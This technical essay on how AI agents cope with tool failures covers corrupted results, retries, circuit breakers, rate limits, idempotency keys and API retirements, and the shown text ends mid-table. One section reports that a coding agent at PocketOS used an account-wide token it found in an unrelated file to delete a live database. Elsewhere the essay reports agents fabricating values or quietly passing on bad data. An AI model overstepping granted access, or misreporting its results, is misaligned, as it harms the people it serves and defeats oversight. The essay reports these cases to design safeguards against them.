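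The two findings can both be right. Kaynar and colleagues changed one step within the same agent, while Kraishan compared separately trained models. Kaynar and colleagues also scored the final answer, whereas Kraishan scored the text that followed one result, so an agent that recognized a bad value and worked around it without saying so counted as not noticing. Some written reasoning seems to help an agent avoid false answers. Three pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning models in general are worse at noticing faults, but they give a designer reason not to assume that a reasoning model will be more careful.

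### A mode switch that relies on the agent's reports

Suppose the shop decides that the refund assistant should enter a degraded mode, in which it records claims but pays nothing, whenever the assistant itself reports a problem with a result. Whether such a switch is any good depends on how common corrupted results are. If a share r of results is corrupted, the agent reports a share d of those, and it also raises a false alarm on a share f of the sound results, then the share of its reports that are right is

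r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose 1 result in 20 is corrupted, and the assistant reports 58.8% of corrupted results (d) and 26.8% of sound ones (f), which are Kraishan's rates. Of 1,000 results, 50 are corrupted, and the assistant reports about 29 of them. It also reports about 255 of the 950 sound results, so only about 10% of its 284 reports are right. The shop would suspend payments about nine times without cause for every time with cause, and the assistant would still miss about 21 corrupted results.

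If each call had an independent 26.8% chance of a false alarm, an agent that made seven calls would report at least one problem in 89% of tasks in which nothing was wrong (1 − 0.732⁷ ≈ 0.89), and would spend most of its time in degraded mode. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Kraishan scored only one call in each trial. An agent's false alarms may cluster in a few confusing tasks or become rarer as it gets used to a tool.

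The rates are also limited because Kraishan's tasks are simulations from one family of tests, and none of the six models was at the frontier by late 2026. The noticing rates depend on what the agents wrote and on a judge that disagreed with the human labels in about one case in seven. A better agent would have a lower f, and f matters most here. With d unchanged, f would have to fall to about 3% for half of the reports to be right.

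### Results from other agents and newer models

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a test for the same problem that developers can run on their own agents. The software records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats the run with the tools' recorded replies, changing exactly one of them. Any difference between the two runs should therefore come from the changed reply. Random variation in the model seems to play little part, since repeating 36 of the scenarios with the same recorded replies gave the same passes and failures.

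The suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. Four types are execution faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions. Another four are data-quality faults: a stale value, two results that contradict each other, an answer to a different question, and an empty result without an error. The rest are attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's reply. To pass a data-quality scenario, the agent must point out the defect. To pass a timeout scenario, it must admit that it has no answer.

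The best of the five agents, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. Average scores by fault type were between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for execution faults, but between 4.2 and 5.2 for data-quality faults. Even the best agent passed only 29 of its 40 data-quality scenarios. In one such scenario, agents had to find India's current population, but the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Three agents presented it as current, and the other two gave about 1.43 billion, a figure from 2024.

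Llama also did badly on some loud failures, passing three of ten timeout scenarios. In one, the agent reported that a schedule was valid after the tool that checks its format had timed out. Adding software that retried failed calls raised the timeout score to ten out of ten but did not help with stale data, where the score went from four to three. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. But their results agree with Kraishan's on the main point, that quiet failures cause agents more trouble.

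Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small tables to analyze and altered the tools' results but not the tables. On 34 numerical tasks in three common agent frameworks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 97 to 100% of the time with unaltered results and 32 to 62% of the time with altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from the same level to between 68 and 85%.

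In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, Sol, Terra and Luna. Each task was to count the records in a catalog that met two or three conditions, and the faulty service miscounted, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of the runs with a fault, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%, although Sol had the highest score of the three, 98.6%, when the service worked.

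Those figures are higher than the 41% of quiet failures missed in Kraishan's study, partly because the test was harder. The catalog returned only a number, with no records to inspect, and the fault recurred on every call. The three models all come from one company, and Dip and colleagues could not release the logs because of their employer's policy. But this kind of fault is realistic. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but wrong queries to 15 public research databases, and 11 had at least one silent fault. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large.

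### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

In Kraishan's last 480 trials, the agent had an extra instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference to how often it noticed failures. The rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the instruct model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, both within chance, and for quiet failures it fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

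An earlier, widely cited experiment seems to show the reverse. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models simple equations and the output of a broken calculator. The models often copied the wrong number, even when they could solve the equation on their own. The researchers then added one sentence to tell the models that the tool can give incorrect answers and ask them to verify its output. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. GPT-4, which had less room to improve, went from 86% to 89%.

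Kraishan's explanation is that the calculator test asked models to judge a single output, while the agents in the newer experiment had to spot an anomaly in the middle of a longer plan. Models could also check the calculator's output themselves. A model that can work out (2 + 3) × 5 has grounds to reject 21, but an agent that asks a booking service for a fare has no other figure to compare it with, and a general instruction to check does not supply one.

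Later results fit this second explanation. Kaynar and colleagues added a line telling agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication after a refused permission fell from 15% to 6% of runs. When the tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38% without the line and 40% with it. In one such case, the tool returned half the rows of a table and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent had not invented anything, so an instruction to be honest did not apply.

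A check can work very well when the model is able to carry it out. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) corrupted one tool result in each of 31 mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the corrupted problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. Both solved all of them when the software held back the first answer and made the model review its work before submitting again. When the review was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85% because the models often did not request it. However, the problems were easy enough to solve without the tool, and the corruption happened only once, so a repeated call returned the right value. Neither condition holds for a shop's agent whose order lookup keeps returning the wrong price.

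Sun and colleagues also found that the smaller models, once warned, rejected many correct outputs. In the mode-switch example, this would raise f, which is already the larger problem.

### Checks that do not rely on the agent

If the agent's own judgment is a poor trigger, the software around it can test each result before the agent uses it. The right test depends on how the result is wrong. *RITE* (2026) tests shopping agents on results that describe a nearly identical product, give a wrong attribute, shift a number or are out of date, and no single check catches all of these.

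A range check compares a value with limits it should never cross. For example, a refund cannot be negative or larger than the order total, and a delivery date cannot come before the order date. These limits don't have to be written by hand. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, collected results from fault-free runs and had a program extract rules that held in every example, such as prices above zero, a fixed set of order statuses or two dates always in the same order. On the harder tasks of a public test, these rules flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and 1.39% of sound results. An earlier version, which checked only the format of results, did much worse. The right-hand column applies the formula above, again with 1 result in 20 corrupted.

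| What triggers the switch | Quiet faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reports (Kraishan) | 58.8% | 26.8% | 10% |
| Format check (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | 55% | 18% | 14% |
| Learned rules (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | 79.6% | 1.39% | 75% |

The learned rules catch more, but most of the improvement in the last column comes from the low rate of false alarms. The rows are only roughly comparable, since the faults and tasks differ. Many of the test faults also broke the kind of rule the program looks for. When Panthi and Abdelfattah instead used faults modeled on reported incidents, detection fell to 46% for those outside the types of rule the program had learned.

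Range checks also miss plausible values attached to the wrong record. Tao and Yin give the example of a tool that correctly reports the highest revenue as 450,000 dollars, well within the normal range, but attributes it to the wrong store. Likewise, if the order lookup returns another customer's order, its price, date and status may all be ordinary. To catch this, the software would have to compare the name or account number on the order with the customer in the conversation.

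A freshness stamp records when a value was last known to be correct, and the software rejects values older than a set limit. In the scenario about India's population, the tool's reply included the year, so a rule refusing figures more than two years old would have rejected the 2011 census figure without any judgment by the agent. Mazumder and Lia suggest such checks for stale data. The limit has to suit the data, since a day may be fine for a product description but far too long for the status of a payment. The stamp must also date the fact rather than the reply, because a cache can send last week's data with today's date.

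A second source can show that a value is wrong even if it is plausible and recent. The price of the kettle should appear both in the shop's order database and in the payment provider's receipt. If one lists 39 euros and the other 49, the software can detect an error but can't tell which figure is right. The comparison helps little if both figures come from the same place, just as a second camera of the same kind helps little against glare. When Tao and Yin corrupted later tool calls as well as the first, agents that had checked a result still adopted wrong answers. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scientific tools, reports that a quiet failure can arise anywhere between the agent and the underlying service, including in the code that connects them. Two databases read through the same faulty connector could therefore return the same wrong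 price.

Sometimes the software can test a service against itself. Dip and colleagues use the fact that, for any conditions A and B, a correct count N must satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the shop had 400 orders last month, 30 of them for kettles. The service should report 30 orders with a kettle and 370 without. If it ignores the kettle filter, it reports 400 for both, which adds up to 800 instead of 400. The test needs two extra queries and no knowledge of the right answer. It cannot detect an error that leaves the total unchanged. If the service counts kettlebells as kettles, it may report 45 and 355, which still add up to 400.

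### What to do when a check fails

Dip and colleagues compared several options for who acts on a failed check. The table shows the share of wrong counts that the GPT-5.6 models gave when the service was faulty.

| Response to a failed check | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Software warns the agent | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Software warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
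| Software withholds the count | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A specific warning, based on evidence that the count was wrong, was nearly enough to stop Sol from reporting it, but made little difference to Terra and none to Luna. Seven openly available models behaved much like Luna. Their stated confidence fell after a warning, and many mentioned the warning in their answers, but they still gave the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Permission to leave the question open helped them a great deal, but how much varied widely by model. The results were consistent only when the software withheld the value from the agent.

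Panthi and Abdelfattah leave the decision to the agent. When a result looks suspect, their software attaches a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools that could do the same job. Across four models, these notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Without the list of tools, they had no measurable effect. An agent that learns only that a price is wrong still can't get the right one if it has no other way to look it up.

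Withholding a value leaves more questions unanswered. When the service was faulty and the software withheld failed results, the open models said the count could not be determined 95.8% of the time and gave a correct count 2.4% of the time, down from 16.4%. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of all tasks met a fault, the models without checks would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With failed results withheld, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. The shop would probably accept fewer answers for payments, where a mistake costs money and a member of staff can look up the price instead, but it might not for questions about opening hours.

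## Tools that stay down and tools that limit requests

An explicit error shows that a call has failed, but often not how long the tool will stay unavailable. The refund assistant may get the same error whether the payment service dropped a single request or will be down until Monday. In the first case it should try again, and in the second it should stop and tell the customer. In Kraishan's trials each fault occurred only once, so another attempt could succeed. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents mainly on faults that lasted for the rest of the task.

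Faults differ in how long they persist. A permanent fault returns on every call until someone repairs the cause, such as an expired password. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, passes without any repair. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, as it might on an overloaded server.

### Building a fault profile from problem reports

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which agents call tools. To offer a tool, such as a weather lookup, a developer writes a program called an MCP server, which any agent that supports the protocol can use. Iannillo and colleagues wanted to test agents on the faults that people report in these servers. In September 2025 they gathered 1,774 public code repositories and collected the threads in which users report problems and developers discuss changes. They had 57,240 threads left after removing duplicates, threads about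 problems building the software, and threads in languages other than English.

A language model, GPT-4o, classified each thread by type of failure and persistence, and two researchers labeled 117 threads by hand as a check. About three-quarters of the threads described no failure. The 13,824 with a clear type and persistence became the fault profile, which sets how likely the test software is to pick each kind of fault. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the profile, wrong or malformed results 19.1%, and delays and missing replies 9.7%. Of all the faults in the profile, 91.3% are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient.

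These are shares of reports, not of calls. People write up recurring faults they can reproduce, but they seldom report a dropped connection that worked a second later. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the profile a stress test. They note that its shape is consistent with a study of 18 space missions, in which 61.4% of 520 software faults were reproducible, although that is well below 91.3%.

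In the experiment, the test software picked a fault from the profile at an agent's first tool call, and if the fault was permanent, it affected every later call to every tool. As a result, all but nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were permanent, and those nine were transient or intermittent. The results therefore show what happens when all of an agent's tools fail and stay down, which is harsher than losing one payment service.

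### How lasting faults affected the agents

Iannillo and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, on 25 tasks, each with the tools of one MCP server. The two sizes have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each ran in three frameworks, which are ready-made software that passes on a model's tool calls and returns the results in a loop. These were LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the framework that comes with MCP-Bench, the public test that supplied the tasks. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times under each of three conditions: a direct connection to the tools, a connection through the test software with no faults, and a connection with faults. That makes 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults.

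A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, and a run that crashed or ran out of time scored 0. The average score for completing the task fell by 60%, from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Unfinished runs explain little of this drop, because the score still fell by 57% among tasks that the agents finished under both conditions. With faults, the agents completed 95.6% of runs on the smaller model and 91.1% on the larger one, so most users would have received an answer, but a much worse one.

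The score doesn't measure how much harm those answers would do. In one run, the agent told the user that it could not reach a map search and offered to try another approach. It scored 0 because it had not done the task, although its behavior was close to what Stolte and colleagues call fail-safe. In another run, the agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3. Its arithmetic may have been correct, but the user could not see that it had skipped the tool. An honest refusal gets almost no points on this scale, even though it is often the best answer available when every tool is down and the task needs live data.

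The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The estimated difference between the two shares was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37, which is wide enough to include a moderate advantage for either model. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26). Both models come from one family and ran with a context limit of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which the larger model's longer outputs use up faster. Neither is near the frontier of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about whether far more capable models cope better.

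The framework may matter more. The table shows how many runs with faults the agents completed and what they did immediately after a faulty call.

| Framework | Completed, 20B model | Completed, 120B model | Called another tool | Called the same tool | Made no further call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 97% | 95% | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| MCP-Bench | 95% | 91% | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 95% | 88% | 33% | 18% | 49% |

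With LangChain, agents lost an estimated 4.26 points when faults were on. The loss was 0.93 points larger with MCP-Bench and 0.84 larger with OpenAI's framework, but the first difference is only just statistically significant and the second is not. Agents using MCP-Bench also made far more tool calls and so met more faults, 8.6 per run against 2.3 with LangChain. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence for a framework effect suggestive, and a stronger claim would be hard to support.

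### Trying again when nothing has changed

After a faulty call, agents tried the same tool again 21% of the time and a different tool 57% of the time. In 38 runs they called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12 calls. Iannillo and colleagues read the larger model's written reasoning in MCP-Bench, the only framework that records it at each step. They found no case where the agent worked out whether a fault was lasting or temporary.

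Instead, the agents usually treated their own request as the problem. One agent with a fortune-telling tool went through four rounds of planning, assuming it had formatted its parameters wrongly. Another, whose three car-price tools had all refused access, wrote "Could stop" in its reasoning and then carried on until the run failed. Changing the arguments is a good response to a renamed parameter, but it cannot restore a service that is down. Switching tools could not help in this experiment either, because the fault affected all of them.

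Whether to retry a failed call depends on how persistent the fault is. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability pⁿ. With a 10% failure rate, two attempts leave a 1% chance of failure and three leave 0.1%. Most requests succeed the first time, so a limit of three attempts results in an average of 1.11 calls per request. If the fault is permanent, p is 1 and retrying doesn't help.

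The assistant cannot see p, but repeated failure is evidence about it. Suppose that 1% of requests arrive while the payment service is down, and that 10% of the others fail by chance. After k failures in a row, the probability that the service is down is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 · 0.1ᵏ)

| Failures in a row | Probability that the service is down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

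Under these assumptions, a single failure is most likely bad luck but three failures most likely mean an outage, so a limit of about three attempts makes sense. A fourth attempt adds very little.

Even a limit of three tries can produce many calls when several layers retry. The code that connects the assistant to the payment provider may try each request three times, the framework may run that code three times, and the model may call the tool three times. During an outage, one refund then causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. On a normal day the same setup makes about 1.1 calls per refund, so people probably won't notice the problem until the provider is failing. With a hundred customers waiting for refunds, the system would send 2,700 requests to a service that may be down because it is overloaded.

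The usual remedy is to retry in one layer only. For an agent, that layer should be ordinary code rather than the model, because each attempt by the model adds text to its context and takes time and money. The most expensive retry loop that Iannillo and colleagues recorded used 107,849 tokens over 52 tool calls. Mazumder and Lia's retrying software fixed the timeouts in their scenarios without involving the model.

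### Waiting periods and circuit breakers

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but two attempts a tenth of a second apart will probably meet the same overload. Programmers therefore make programs wait between attempts and often double the wait each time, a method called exponential backoff. With waits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, the seventh attempt comes 63 seconds after the first and succeeds if the outage lasted one minute. A program that tried every second would have sent more than 60 requests by then. A small random change to each wait keeps programs that failed at the same time from all retrying at the same time.

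Agents have more time than vehicles to respond to a fault. A car at 72 km/h covers 20 meters for every second it spends checking whether a camera has recovered. The refund assistant can wait an hour with little harm, as long as it tells the customer. It can therefore find out how long a fault lasts before it changes mode, whereas a vehicle often has to slow down first.

A circuit breaker is a piece of software that stops calls to a failing service, much as an electrical breaker cuts off a faulty circuit. It has three states:

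- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after a set number of failures, the breaker rejects every call at once without contacting the service.
- Half-open: after a pause, it lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the pause starts again.

Suppose the breaker opens after five failures in a row and tries again every minute. If 10% of calls fail at random, the chance that five given calls in a row all fail is 1 in 100,000. During a one-hour outage with ten refund requests a minute, trying each request three times would produce 1,800 calls. The breaker would reduce that to about 65, and most customers would learn immediately that refunds are delayed.

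The breaker can also serve as the mode switch, since the assistant's own reports were not reliable enough for this. When it opens, the shop's software removes the payment tool from the assistant's list, and the assistant records claims without paying them. All the shop's conversations can share one breaker, so when one customer's refund reveals a fault, the breaker also protects the next customer. The trial call should do no harm if the service is only half working. Looking up an old payment is harmless, but the provider's lookup may work while its payments do not, so the first real refund after the breaker closes is still partly a test.

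Breakers usually count errors, so they don't trip when a tool returns bad data without an error. When the test software permanently corrupted results, the calls still came back as successes and the agents kept going, averaging 7.5 faulty calls per run, compared with 4.2 for permanent explicit errors. An ordinary breaker would have stayed closed. The shop can avoid this by having its breaker count any result that fails a range or freshness check as a failure.

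### Soft and hard rate limits

A service may also refuse calls while it is working normally. Many providers set a rate limit, a maximum number of requests per minute or per day. A soft limit temporarily rejects extra requests, usually with the web's standard code 429 ("too many requests") and sometimes with the number of seconds to wait. The agent should wait before trying again. A hard limit blocks the account until someone resolves the problem with the provider, so waiting doesn't help.

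Suppose the payment provider accepts 60 requests a minute, and 200 customers ask for refunds at once after a faulty batch of kettles. If each refund takes two calls, the 400 calls need at least 6 minutes and 40 seconds whatever the assistant does. Retries lengthen this if the provider also counts rejected calls. The software should queue the refunds and release them at the permitted rate. A rate limit resembles an operating condition more than a broken part, because the provider publishes it in advance and the shop can write it into the envelope in Shakeri's form, as "requests per minute ≤ 60".

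*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested how agents handle soft and hard rate limits, timeouts, dropped connections, partial, stale and empty replies, and schema drift. The agents worked on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and a program checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger held a confirmed seat. In the main fault setting, 17.5% of tool calls had a fault. Unlike the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, these came and went from one call to the next, so two attempts in a row would have failed about 3% of the time if every fault had been an explicit error.

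Gupta also ran fault types separately, with 80 runs for each row.

| Faults | Tasks passed | Runs passed out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 79 |
| Partial replies only | 97.50% | 78 |
| Mixed faults | 96.25% | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and that agents handle timeouts well. But the best and worst rows differ by only four runs. If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The paper also reports no results for the heavier setting, the only mixed one with hard limits.

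Gupta's description of the failures is more useful than the ranking. After a rate-limit error, agents tended to abandon the task, although the limit would have passed. The agents in the MCP experiment often made the opposite mistake, retrying tools that would never recover. In both cases the agents lacked a reliable sign of how long the fault would last. A code such as 429 provides one only if the software around the agent acts on it.

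More deliberation did not clearly help either. Gupta compared ReAct, in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its failed attempt. The ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. The Reflexion agents made 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct. The difference in recovery could also be chance. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are several generations old.

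### Payments that may or may not have gone through

Retrying an order lookup is harmless because reading a record twice changes nothing, but if a payment times out, the money may already have moved, and a retry could send it again.

Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds of 49 euros, 1% of them time out, and the money has moved in half of those cases. If the assistant always tries again, it pays about 50 customers twice, at a cost of 2,450 euros. If it never tries again, about 50 other customers get nothing, so no number of attempts avoids both errors.

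The solution is to make the payment idempotent, which means that carrying out the request several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Some commands already work this way. A car's computer can repeat the command to hold the brakes at a certain pressure without braking any harder. "Pay 49 euros" does not, so the shop attaches an idempotency key, a unique label for this refund:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates the key and stores it with the claim.
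2. It sends the payment request together with the key.
3. The provider carries out the payment and saves the result under the key.
4. If the request times out, the software sends it again with the same key.
5. The provider finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the provider pays now.

Every attempt at the same refund has to use the same key. If the assistant created a new key for each attempt, the provider would treat each as a new payment. A language model is likely to make this mistake, since Kraishan's agents mostly changed the arguments when they retried a call. The code around the model should therefore create the key and keep it outside the model's context, where shortening the conversation cannot delete it.

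A provider may delete keys after a fixed period, such as a day, and repeating the request after that would pay again. If the provider doesn't support keys, the software can check whether a refund for the order already exists before it repeats the request. This protects less well, because a payment still in progress may not show up yet. If neither option is available, the software should refer a payment timeout straight to a member of staff.

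The appropriate reaction thus depends both on how long the fault is likely to last and on what the call does.

| What the assistant's software receives | How long the fault may last | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on an order lookup | Unknown | Up to three attempts with growing waits |
| Timeout on a payment | Unknown | The same, with the same idempotency key |
| "Too many requests", wait 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Queue the request |
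| Account suspended | Until staff and provider resolve it | Stop payments and alert staff |
| Credential refused | Until someone replaces it | Stop payments, record claims and alert staff |

### An agent that found another credential

The last row of the table describes a fault that an agent can easily make worse. In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to April 24.

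Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane said the agent had found the access token it used in an unrelated file. The token was created to manage web domains, and Crane said he had not known it could also delete volumes.

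Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token gave access to the whole account, the broadest of the four levels that Railway offers. He describes the deletion as the agent's attempt to fix "something unrelated" but does not mention a mismatched credential, so that detail comes only from Crane. As Futurism points out, Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation, which is not fully reliable. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a plausible answer that may not match what led to the action.

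A wrong credential is a permanent fault, since retrying will not make it valid. The agent at PocketOS could have stopped and asked for a new one, which would have taken a few minutes. Instead, it looked for another way to finish the task. This is often sensible, and it was the most common reaction in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, but the PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had given it for that task. A degraded mode should reduce what an agent is permitted to do, whereas this agent ended up able to do more.

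Written rules did not prevent the deletion. One rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which are instructions to a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion went through Railway's API, so the rule did not literally cover it, even if it was meant to. A token limited to the staging environment would have blocked the deletion however the agent read its instructions. The equivalent for the refund assistant is to keep staff logins and other payment credentials out of every file it can open. If the payment service then refuses its credential, the assistant can only record the claim, as its rule requires.

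PocketOS was lucky to get its data back. Crane first said that the newest backup he could recover was three months old, but Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1 that the API now allows the same 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is fair for the permanent loss of a volume through this one function, but an agent that finds an account-wide token can still make every other change the token permits.

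## APIs that change or are withdrawn

After the PocketOS incident, Railway made API deletions reversible, which changed what an existing request does. Most customers benefit, but a program that deletes a volume to erase someone's personal data and immediately reports the data gone is now wrong for up to 48 hours, and it receives no error. Unlike an outage, which ends when the provider repairs its service, this mismatch lasts until the agent's operators update it, because nothing is broken on the provider's side.

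### Renamed fields, new units and withdrawn services

Suppose the shop's order lookup renames its "order_id" field to "order_ref". The refund assistant still sends "order_id", and the service rejects the call with an explicit error. Kraishan's agents noticed such errors about nine times in ten. But a service rejects an outdated name only if it checks the names it receives. Most of the public databases that Dip and colleagues queried ignored a misnamed filter, so if a filter there were renamed, a call using the old name would succeed but return a wrong answer.

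A change of unit causes no error, even at first. If the payment provider switches from euros to cents and keeps the field name "amount", the assistant sends 49 for the broken kettle and the customer receives 49 cents. The provider reports success. If the order lookup switches to cents instead, the kettle is listed as 4,900, which is above the 200-euro limit, so the refund goes to the supervisor. A sachet of descaler that cost 1.50 euros is listed as 150, and the assistant refunds 150 euros without asking anyone. The rule that a refund cannot exceed the order total doesn't prevent this, because the total comes from the same lookup. A provider that has to change a unit can also rename the field, for instance to "amount_cents", so that software using the old name gets an error.

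A provider can also withdraw a service on an announced date, after which every call fails. An agent without that date cannot distinguish the withdrawal from an outage.

### How often changed interfaces cause faults

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sorted 385 real faults by type, symptom and root cause. They collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 public projects for building or running agents, drew a sample with the same mix of projects, and read each item by hand. Data schema mismatches were the root cause of 28.0% of the faults. Dependency drift, in which outside software changes and the agent's code does not keep up, was the root cause of 21.9%.

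The figures don't show that half of all agent faults come from changed interfaces, because none of the 14 categories isolates API changes. A schema mismatch can exist without any change, as when a program crashed because one of its own functions returned nothing where the calling code expected a group of values. Dependency drift includes trouble with installing software packages, which belongs to a category of 72 faults. Only 11 faults, about 3%, arose when an agent called a tool, and some of those were mistakes in the call. In one case that did involve an API change, tests of Microsoft's AutoGen framework failed after OpenAI changed its API. That case is counted among the faults between an agent and its language model.

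The sample also leans towards changes that somebody noticed and fixed in public. Frameworks accounted for 234 of the faults and finished applications for only 37, so a shop whose supplier quietly changed a unit would probably not appear. Another 47 faults concerned the handling of failures, including code that suppressed error messages. Such code can hide the error caused by a rename before the agent sees it. The published category counts add up to 370 rather than 385, so the shares are approximate.

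Few experiments test changed interfaces on their own. Gupta attributes schema drift to mismatched API versions but did not test it separately. In Kraishan's trials, a renamed parameter added 1.9 steps to the agents' work, but it occurred only once per trial. After a real rename, each new conversation starts with the same outdated schema, so the assistant has to rediscover the new name for every customer. At 300 refunds a day, this would add about 570 steps daily until someone corrected the configuration.

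### The end of OpenAI's Assistants API

OpenAI's Assistants API let developers store an assistant's model choice, instructions, tool list and conversations on OpenAI's servers. In March 2025 OpenAI released a successor, the Responses API, and announced plans to end the older service in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company notified developers on August 26, 2025, that the Assistants API would close on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that it closed on that date.

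To migrate, developers had to replace assistants with "prompts", threads with "conversations" and runs with "responses", and their own code had to take over work such as repeating tool calls and shortening the history. When OpenAI (2025) announced the closure on its forum, it said that the successor now matched the old API's features. Developers disagreed. One had an application that created assistants automatically, but a person had to create each prompt by hand in OpenAI's dashboard. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw prompts too, on November 30. A developer who followed the migration guide that spring therefore faces a second migration deadline 96 days after the first.

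The day after the Assistants API shutdown, a developer reported on OpenAI's forum that it had taken down their company's help bot (*Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, 2026). The bot's searchable documents were intact, but the developer's attempts to read its stored instructions returned only a 404 "not found" error. A colleague who had since left had written the instructions in the dashboard, and nobody had kept a copy. OpenAI's documentation chatbot still described the closed API route as working, and the developer lost time disproving this.

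Others in the thread said that OpenAI's emails had mentioned the API's retirement but not the deletion of stored content. One person knew about the retirement but not that their own team used the API. These are unverified accounts from people with a grievance, but the migration guide confirms that developers can no longer retrieve old conversations. A year's notice was ample for anyone who knew that their product depended on the API. In *Deprecation Notice* (2025), a post on the software company Zoho's help forum, a customer pasted OpenAI's email and asked what it meant for people using the integration.

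Other retirements at OpenAI come with less notice:

| What OpenAI is retiring | Notice given | Shutdown date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | August 26, 2025 | August 26, 2026 | 365 |
| First GPT-5 model (version of August 2025) | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 |
| Reusable prompts | June 3, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 180 |
| Chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 | May 8, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 94 |

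Preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice, so a shop that reviews its suppliers' announcements every six months could miss a retirement. The table also shows that the model an agent depends on has an end date. OpenAI recommends replacing that first GPT-5 model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the most wrong counts in Dip and colleagues' unchecked runs. A shop that switches models should therefore repeat its fault tests, even if every tool stays the same.

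### Signals that a provider can send

Emails and web pages reach people, if they reach anyone. A provider can also send signals that software can read.

| Signal | What it conveys | What the agent's software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Which edition of the interface applies | Request the tested version, and test the next one before switching |
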